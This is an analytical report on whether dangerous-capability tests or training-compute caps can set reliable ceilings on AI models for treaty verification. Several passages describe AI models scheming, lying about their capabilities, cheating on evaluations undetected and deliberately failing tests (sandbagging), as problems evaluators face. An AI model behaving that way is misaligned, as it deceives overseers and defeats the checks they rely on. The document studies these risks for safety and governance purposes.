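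Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. A rough calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose that the conclusion depends on six claims: that the list of attacks is adequate, the tasks are representative, the threshold is right, the test formats cover the threat, the elicitation was sufficient and the model did not sandbag. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is

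$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%.$$

If the argument depends on six independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. At 99% each, it is about 94%. The remaining 26% or 6% is the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the chance that the model is dangerous. A wider safety margin can make some of the claims more likely to hold, because a lower threshold leaves room for errors in the human scores and for better elicitation. But it cannot help if the developer left an important attack off its list of attacks.

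### Why start with the easiest attack

No developer can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues start with the least sophisticated ones and let failure there count against harder ones too. This works if harder attacks require everything that easier ones do and more. Let $S_{\text{easy}}$ be the set of skills that the easy attack needs and $S_{\text{hard}}$ the set that the hard attack needs. If

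$$S_{\text{easy}} \subseteq S_{\text{hard}},$$

then a model that lacks a skill for the easy attack also lacks a skill for the hard one. If the hard attack uses a different set of skills, failure at the easy one may say nothing about it.

People usually judge which attack is easiest by how hard it would be for a person. A confident caller may find it easy to talk an employee into revealing a password, but few people could search a million lines of code for a flaw. A language model might be good at reading the code but bad at the phone call, so an inspector who tested only the call would be falsely reassured. The inspector could guard against this by testing several routes that depend on different skills, although each would need its own tasks and human scores.

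A model may also help some people more than others. An expert can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so a model that doesn't help a data analyst might still save an expert months of work. A model's failure to turn a non-expert into an apprentice is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help a host state's military hacking unit.

Goemans and colleagues mention two other gaps in their argument. It covers attackers becoming more skilled, but AI could also let attackers of the same skill strike more often or at a larger scale. It also leaves out AI systems attacking on their own, a possibility they considered speculative in 2024.

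### Alarms along the way

An alarm set just below the dangerous level gives little warning. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed a series of earlier alarms. They compare a dangerous capability to burgling a vault. A thief must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and must be able to pick locks before breaking into the vault. Pistillo and Stix group these precursory capabilities into zones by how close they are to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

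Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and understand that people can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Later it can lie about its capabilities, and in the last zone it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

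Once a model can hide its capabilities, failing tests for the later zones is only weak evidence that it lacks the capabilities being tested, because it may have failed on purpose. A ceiling on scheming would therefore have to be based on results from the earlier zones, where the model still lacks the abilities it would need to deceive its evaluators.

Zones measure the safety margin in steps instead of percentage points. The inspector might certify, for example, that a model still lacks a skill that comes three steps before the red line. How much warning this gives depends on how fast models move through the steps, since a single training run could cover several. It also depends on whether models acquire the skills in the expected order, which only experiments can settle.

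Developers would first have to agree on the steps. In 2024, Anthropic listed eight simpler abilities as precursors to dangerous autonomy or earlier checkpoints for it, OpenAI listed seven, and Google DeepMind listed two. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* also objects that the thresholds in company policies are often just levels of capability, with no claim that reaching one is necessary for reaching the next. Pistillo and Stix want a common, complete list, but they describe their own list for scheming as only an illustration.

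Pistillo and Stix recommend that developers report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes would then warn one another, if the recipient could keep the information secure. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that each precursor could also trigger its own safety measures. Pistillo and Stix compare their proposal to the licensing of nuclear plants in the United States, where operators must state a plant's maximum power in advance. But instruments can measure a plant's power, while an AI developer reports what its own tests find, so a state that wanted to hide its progress could test less thoroughly.

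### The hardest test that anyone could run

Karnofsky's (2024) essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts from dangerous capabilities and works backwards to the tests. It discusses commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protections Y in place, and will delay the model if we have to", where the capability X is called a tripwire. Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. To qualify as a tripwire, a capability should pose a threat with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

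One of his two tripwires for cyberattacks is the ability to greatly strengthen the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources. The other is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. Neither involves amateurs, so a developer who tested only the easiest attacks could pass a model that crossed either tripwire.

Karnofsky noticed that most tests in 2024 were much easier than the tripwires. For example, companies asked models questions about biological weapons, which is much easier than coaching an amateur through making one. A model that failed such a test was clearly far from the tripwire, but passing didn't show how close a model was. The test would therefore stop being useful once models could pass it, which is when the question would become urgent.

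He therefore suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper ones, but they would have to argue that a model that fails the cheaper test would also fail the limit eval.

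This splits the inference into two claims. The first is that a model that fails the cheap test would also fail the limit eval, and the second is that a model that fails the limit eval could not do the real task. Evaluators can check the first claim by giving both tests to several models. Among the models that pass the limit eval, the share that fail the cheap test gives an estimate of the miss rate, which nobody can measure for attacks on real grids. The second claim remains a matter of judgement, but a very realistic test like the limit eval is closer to the real task than a quiz is.

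A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in practice, because controlled tests differ from the real world, but there would be no harder test left to show this. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

### Margins in company policies

Several developers have published policies that use such thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that the thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

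Anthropic (2023) built a safety margin into its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigned a model to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The threshold for the second criterion was a 50% success rate on a list of laboratory tasks, with nobody trying to stop the model. Since people would try to stop it in the real world, a model could cross the threshold well before it became uncontrollable.

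The policy also allowed for better elicitation. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous capability or could gain it through improvements costing less than 1% of what its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, evaluators had to consider improvements worth up to $1 million. That is far more than a criminal with $1,000 could spend. But Goemans and colleagues assume that a well-resourced state spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, so the same allowance would be too small for an inspector assessing what a state could do.

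A margin also has to cover progress between tests. If capability doubles every $D$ months and evaluators test every $T$ months, the margin $M$, measured in doublings, should satisfy

$$M \geq \frac{T}{D} + e + u,$$

where $e$ is the possible gain from better elicitation and $u$ is the measurement error. At the faster of AISI's two estimates, a doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow 1.6 times between tests three months apart and 2.4 times between tests six months apart, before any allowance for $e$ or $u$.

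Stelling and colleagues found that few companies had committed to a schedule for re-evaluating their models. Anthropic was the only one to specify both a time interval and an increase in compute. The Korean company Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised them at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. Without a schedule, outsiders can't tell whether a company's safety margin is wide enough.

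Later policies relied less on fixed levels. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to attest that a model was "sufficiently far" from each dangerous threshold, a margin expressed in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment that it would pause regardless of what competitors did.

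Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that if one developer paused alone, competitors with weaker protections might set the pace. In place of safety levels, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it gives some numbers for the thresholds. For automated AI research, one sign would be that the rate of progress had doubled, plausibly in part because of AI. On warnings before that point, it says only that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

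Google DeepMind's policy also became less precise between versions 2.0 and 3.0, according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company also merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one definition, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's internal practice may be stricter than its published policy. But a treaty partner would have only the published policy, and could not check how far a model is from a vaguely defined threshold.

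The flexibility lets a company respond to new evidence without rewriting its policy, but it is harder to use between rivals. Anthropic warns that one party's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that third parties judge the arguments and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

### When a developer can no longer argue from inability

An inability argument ends when the model passes the tests that supported it and the developer has no harder test that the model fails. The developer then cannot rule the capability out, even though it may not be able to show that the model has it. This can happen quickly. A ceiling based on Claude Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower would have lasted only from April to May 2026.

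In 2023, Anthropic placed Claude 2 below ASL-3 because the model's information about biological and chemical weapons was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to pose a significant risk. The company also warned that the next generation of models might qualify for ASL-3. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against amateurs who want help with known types of these weapons, so its case for safety there now rests on the protections rather than on the model being incapable. The protections include filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them.

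For sabotage by AI systems themselves, the same policy describes the change in general terms. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

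A company can switch from arguing that its model is incapable to arguing that its safeguards work, because it controls the safeguards and the people it fears are outsiders. In a treaty, the inspecting state fears the host state, which can switch off its own filters. If the inspector can no longer argue that the model is incapable, showing that the public version refuses dangerous requests would not restore the ceiling.

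## The case that tests cannot set an upper bound and that compute should be limited instead

Some researchers doubt that an inspector could ever show that a model is unable to attack a power grid, however many tests it fails. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests cannot set an upper bound as long as evaluators can only watch what a model does, and that more thorough testing would not solve the problem. They wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers AI much smarter than people a threat to human survival. In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would limit the compute used to train models instead of what the models can do.

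### Why more testing would not settle the question

When a model's score stops rising, the evaluators may have reached the model's limit or may just have run out of ideas for improving the score. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell which. Somebody may still find a better method, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. This is a problem for the advice that evaluators should continue until further work barely improves the score.

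Evaluators who test the parts of an attack separately also have to allow for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its prompt without further training. For example, a model that knows nothing about the protocol a power company's equipment uses might learn it from a manual that the attacker pastes in. Barnett and Thiergart consider a model that has some of the skills for a dangerous task but lacks others, and a model that narrowly fails at all of them. Evaluators would find it hard to predict whether either model could learn what it lacks.

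Modest gains in each skill can produce a large gain in the whole task. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps and the model succeeds at each step half the time. It completes the attack 3% of the time. If a manual raises the model's success rate at each step to 80%, it completes the attack 33% of the time.

### When the warning comes too late

When a model fails the precursor tasks, the developer has room to scale up by a certain amount, with less confidence the further it goes, and the evaluators test again before that room runs out. Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways in which this could turn out:

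- The precursor appears early, a test detects it, and the developer puts protections in place before the dangerous capability arrives.
- The precursor appears early, but the gap is smaller than expected and the dangerous capability arrives before the next test.
- The dangerous capability arrives without the precursor having appeared beforehand, so there is no warning period.

A simple calculation shows how far more frequent testing would help. Suppose that evaluators test each time training compute has grown by a factor of $r$, that they always detect the precursor if it is there, and that the dangerous capability needs $g$ times as much compute as the precursor. If $g$ is at least as large as $r$, a test always falls inside the gap. If $g$ is smaller, and the precursor is equally likely to appear anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a warning is

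$$P(\text{warning}) = \frac{\ln g}{\ln r}.$$

If evaluators test at every fourfold increase in compute, and the dangerous capability appears at twice the compute of its precursor ($g = 2$), the chance that a test falls between the two is 50%. Testing at every doubling would raise it to 100%. But if the two capabilities appear together, $g$ is 1 and the chance is zero, however often evaluators test.

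Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a single cause could produce both the precursor ability and the dangerous one. A better elicitation method, for instance, might improve both at the same time. They also point out that a developer could cross the gap between the two without using more compute, through better algorithms or better use of an existing model. Evaluators who scheduled their tests by compute alone would then miss the change. Barnett and Thiergart do not estimate how likely these possibilities are.

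### Certainty and probability

These arguments rule out establishing a ceiling with certainty. An inspector might accept a probability instead, such as a 95% chance that the model cannot attack the grid. Barnett and Thiergart's objection partly applies here too, because evaluators who may have overlooked a better elicitation method cannot be sure that a capable model would have passed their tests.

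The effect of this doubt depends on its size. In the earlier made-up example with a miss rate of 10%, a failure cut the chance that the model could attack the grid from 20% to 3.4%. Now suppose that the inspector also allows a one in five chance that the evaluators have missed an important method, in which case 80% of capable models would fail. The overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 24\%,$$

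and the chance that the model is capable after failing is 7.9%. The failure is still useful evidence, but it no longer supports a claim of 95%.

The inspector cannot get the figure of one in five from the test, but could estimate it by counting how often past models' scores rose sharply after the evaluators had finished. That assumes that future methods will resemble past ones and that the host state has no method unknown to the inspector. Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore succeeds against any probability based on test results alone, but not against one that includes an explicit allowance for capabilities the tests failed to elicit. Two rivals may never agree on how large that allowance should be.

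Others have more confidence in failed tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It also quotes AISI as saying that tests cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. Both statements can be true, since a model may well be safe even if no one can certify it. Righetti's "probably" may be enough for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but not for a state that fears an attack on its grid.

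### Whose elicitation counts

Barnett and Thiergart concede that their objection is weaker when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Attackers can't use an ability that nobody can draw out of the model, so evaluators don't have to find the model's true limit, only to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A company can give its evaluators an advantage by letting them use a version without safety training or train the model further on dangerous tasks. The advantage lasts only while the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that define it, away from attackers.

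Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle against amateurs, but that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats. The same approach would do little to help a treaty inspector, because the host state already has the weights.

The limit on the objection does not apply if the model acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had elicited. It might also fail tests on purpose. Goemans and colleagues relied on fine-tuning to expose deliberate failure, and Barnett and Thiergart agree that fine-tuning might work where people can supply examples of good performance, such as attacks on known software flaws. But nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no person has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear, even in principle, how evaluators could reliably detect a model's ability to invent such attacks.

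The timing of a test matters more for models that might cause harm by acting on their own. If the worry is misuse, evaluators can test a finished model, and the developer can decide not to release it. But a model that acts on its own could do harm during training or internal use. A test of the finished model might then come too late, and the developer would need to know what the model could do before training it.

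### From capabilities to compute

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart recommended giving outside auditors the same access as the developer, improving security, and setting conservative "red lines", test results at which a developer must halt until it has a better argument for safety. They did not propose a limit on compute. The following year, Barnett helped write MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none.

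Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before a training run, whereas a developer can calculate in advance how many operations the run will use. For comparison, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons.

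A limit on compute is also easier to verify between rival states. Negotiators decide once how much compute is acceptable, and the inspector then only has to check whether anyone has used more. Under a limit on capabilities, the inspector would have to infer what each new model could do from tests that the host state can influence. The host could still cheat on a compute limit by hiding chips, but training a large model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

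A limit on training does not cover everything that affects a model's abilities. The draft has a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations for further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and the weights of many were public. It has no such limit on better prompts or software. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at a critical task, and that using more computation to answer questions may make training less important. The elicitation problem that Barnett and Thiergart raised therefore also applies to models trained within the limit.

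### Where to put the cap

Other proposals put the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. MIRI's proposal has the lowest limit, at $10^{24}$ operations, followed by Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* at $10^{25}$. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at $10^{27}$ and would require a licence above $10^{25}$. The other four deal with verification and do not specify a limit.

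The highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an earlier form of Epoch's index, gives a rough idea of how much that matters. On this scale, models trained in the same way gained an average of 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of their compute rose by one. A thousandfold increase would therefore add

$$0.168 \times \ln 1000 \approx 1.16 \text{ points}.$$

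GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the same scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 1.05. If the relationship holds at this size, going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ would raise the score about as much as going from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The slope comes from only three families of Llama models and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20, so the increase from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Deciding which of these levels is safe requires an inference from compute to capability. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They chose $10^{24}$ because they don't expect models trained at that scale with mid-2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and because it leaves some room for better algorithms. For the lower threshold of $10^{22}$, they note that models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. These judgements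 rest on what people have and haven't seen existing models do, and Barnett and Thiergart consider that kind of evidence too weak to set an upper bound.

The safety margin makes this less of a contradiction than it seems. MIRI's cap of $10^{24}$ operations is a third of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Thousands of people had used models about that capable without a catastrophe, so a cap below that level does not depend on one evaluation team's skill. To set a cap of $10^{27}$, the drafters would have had to judge models that people had far less experience with at the time.

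Earlier proposals also show how much the choice of threshold depends on judgement. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil suggested in 2023 that regulation should start at $10^{21}$ operations, and others suggested $10^{23}$, $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$. Miotti's later proposal starts licensing at $10^{25}$, ten thousand times the 2023 figure.

### Better algorithms erode the cap

Even if negotiators choose the right number, it will not stay right. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a run at the cap $C$ can match a model that would originally have needed

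$$C_{\text{equivalent}} = C \times g^t.$$

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a cap of $10^{24}$ operations would, after two years, allow training a model that originally took $9 \times 10^{24}$. If it fell sixfold each year, the cap would allow one that originally took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$. At the threefold rate, DeepSeek could train a model as capable as V3 within MIRI's cap after one year.

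The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects similar figures, including a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

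Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no gain at all) to 50. To get this figure, its authors first measured how much capability rose with compute within a family of models, which is the slope of 0.168. They then found that capability at a given amount of compute had risen by 0.297 points a year among the strongest models, and converted that into a saving in compute:

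$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The slope is in the exponent, so a small error in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 models gave an estimate of a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 models gave twentyfold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when it was based on the models with the best algorithms instead of the strongest models overall.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress at 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes gains from further training after the main phase, which was the focus of the study by Ho and colleagues. It may be too high if developers trained the newer models to do well on the benchmarks, or if those models used more computation when answering. A treaty would still have to account for further training, because a developer at the compute cap would have good reason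 to use it.

The table shows how these rates would affect a cap of $10^{24}$ operations. The last column gives the time until a model that originally needed $10^{24}$ operations would need only $10^{22}$, which MIRI's draft allows anyone to use without approval.

| Yearly gain | Original compute matched after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady | Years until $10^{22}$ is enough |
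|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 |
| 6× | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.6 |
| 16× | $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.7 |
| 60× | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.1 |

At the highest rate, the strictest of the four caps would after two years permit models that originally needed more compute than the loosest cap allows. The uncertainty is as much of a problem as the speed, because negotiators would not know which rate applied. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms, in which case a ban on algorithm research alone would not prevent that part of the gain.

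The rate of algorithmic progress might also fall under a compute cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may result from training at larger scale. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so improvements that work best in large runs would look like steady progress. Developers who could not train larger models might then gain less each year than in the past.

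Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that progress would continue under a fixed cap on training compute. Better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the 0.55 points a year that the strongest models had been gaining while compute also grew. On the central estimate, a cap with no limits on research would slow progress by a little under half.

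### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Supporters of a compute limit expect this erosion, and most plan to lower the limit over time. Miotti and Wasil proposed that states meet at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler, writing about compute thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the cap at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower cap, perhaps because it believed that algorithms were improving more slowly than the other claimed.

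The technical body could decide when to lower the cap by testing the models that states had trained within it. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's argument, because if a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, the cap is too high, but nobody has to treat a failed test as proof that the cap is low enough.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that in practice, 100 chips could exceed a cap of $10^{24}$ operations in about ten months, while exceeding a cap of $10^{27}$ in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 such chips if nobody is trying to hide it, but detection gets much harder below that size. If someone is trying to hide it, they cannot rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips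 going undetected. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. Lowering the cap therefore makes it safer in terms of capability but easier to break in secret.

For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI or makes such systems much more capable. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an agreed list. They warn that without these restrictions, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and inspectors could not monitor every one. They also worry about sudden advances. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

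Scher and colleagues think that states could monitor the research because few people can do it. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and protect those who report violations. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, but they can't know how capable a model $10^{24}$ operations can produce unless they also know what those researchers have discovered.

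## Whether sharp jumps are real and can be seen coming

Any ceiling on future models, whether based on test scores or training compute, can fail if a capability arrives suddenly. The term "emergent" for such a capability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei and colleagues (2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and their scores did not predict it. Typically, models do no better than guessing until training passes a certain scale, and then scores climb steeply.

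Smaller models may lack an ability however evaluators test them, but whether anyone could have predicted its appearance in larger models depends partly on what the evaluators chose to measure. An evaluator who counts only finished tasks may be surprised by an ability that a colleague with a finer measure sees coming.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many of the reported jumps to how tests are scored. Tests often give credit only for an exact match, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. If researchers instead record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the same models often improve smoothly. Ruan and colleagues' smooth curves for supposedly emergent tasks also suggest that some jumps come from how people plot the results.

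Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) accept only part of this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They scored models by the probability of the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. They add that the result people care about may itself be all-or-nothing, and that a measure that shows smooth progress may be hard to find. Lourie and colleagues also cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

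### Fifty steps in a row

An attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to black out a city has not blacked out the city. Suppose that the steps are independent and that the model succeeds at each one with probability $p$. It then completes the whole attack with probability

$$P = p^{50}.$$

The table gives the results for four values of $p$. The second column assumes that the attack stops at the first failed step.

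| Success per step | Average steps completed | Success at the whole attack | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 95% | 18 | 8% | 45% |
| 98% | 31 | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 39 | 60% | under 0.1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues could point to the first column, where the model has gained nine percentage points, and say that nothing sudden has happened. The owner of the grid would see a sudden jump in the third column, where the same model has gone from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not. Both would be right, but the third column is the one that matters for a ceiling, because the harm depends on finishing the attack. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill helps only an evaluator who measures that skill.

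An evaluator who measures the model's success rate on single steps needs a very precise estimate to predict its success on a long task. If the model succeeds in 95% of 400 single-step trials, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 93% to 97%. Its chance of completing 50 steps in a row would then be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The evaluator would need about 7,300 trials to narrow that range to between 6% and 10%.

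Counting the steps a model completes is a compromise that requires fewer attempts. In the table, the count doubles from 9 to 18, while ten attempts at the full task might still all fail. The AI Security Institute (AISI) scores its simulated attacks both by steps completed and by whether the model finishes the whole attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation they used during the attack.

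Real steps are not independent, and this can make the jump sharper. Suppose a model with a 90% success rate per step learns to notice its own failures and try again once. If the second try is as good as the first, the failure rate per step drops from 10% to 1%, and success at the whole attack rises from 0.5% to 60%. An inspector who tested only first tries would have seen no progress, because the success rate on those is still 90%.

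An attack can also fail entirely because the model lacks a single skill. OpenAI describes something like this in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.5. The model spent days searching widely used, well-defended software for flaws and found credible leads, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the model's weak judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker can control. High scores on the other parts of the work do not show when models will acquire that judgement.

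### How common irregular progress is

The 50-step example is arithmetic, and real tasks might behave better or worse. Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39% for tasks that follow a simple trend comes from 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in an earlier study. The trend relates each task to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, so a task score that followed loss would also be predictable. The formula they looked for was

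$$y = a e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score on the task and $x$ is a version of the loss. Eighteen tasks fitted it closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five types:

| Type | What happens as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction, for example by falling and then rising |
| Noisy | Scores improve, but with wide scatter |
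| Trendless | No pattern is visible |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat and then rise steeply |

Only the breakthrough tasks are emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, so 61% overstates the share of tasks with sudden jumps. The other types can still undermine a ceiling. If a simulated attack is a nonmonotonic task, scores that have fallen from one model to the next may rise in the following model, even though a falling trend seems more reassuring to an inspector than a flat one.

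The type can also change with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and Magnusson's group had used, and found that three behaved differently in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Gadre's study covered a wider range of losses and showed a trend.

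Even the text on which researchers measure loss affects the results. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on another collection, RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, models with the same loss did about equally well on a sentence-completion test, whichever collection they had been trained on. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On a test of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. Two states that agreed to track loss would therefore also have to agree on the text, the question format and the range of models, and each choice could favour one side's conclusion.

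These results come from two research projects that used ordinary academic tasks, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the projects may share unknown biases. They also think better methods could make more tasks predictable, just as training neural networks was once unreliable and became routine. The BoolQ result supports this, since its irregularity came from the choice of models. But an inspector can't count on such an improvement for a dangerous task, because nobody knows in advance whether a wider range of models would reveal a trend.

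### What training loss reveals

Some of the irregularity may arise during training, before the model is tested on any task. Developers choose settings for each training run, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data, and small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted trends in loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. No trend was visible when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size. A rough trend appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. They add that these errors carry over into predictions of task scores and grow larger. Outsiders who work from published models can't control how carefully the developers tuned them.

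The same paper relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or design. This is compatible with sudden jumps because it does not show how capabilities change as loss falls. If a laboratory's new model had the same training data as an old one and no lower loss, an inspector could reasonably expect no new abilities before any further training. If the loss were lower, the inspector would not know whether it had fallen far enough for capabilities to jump.

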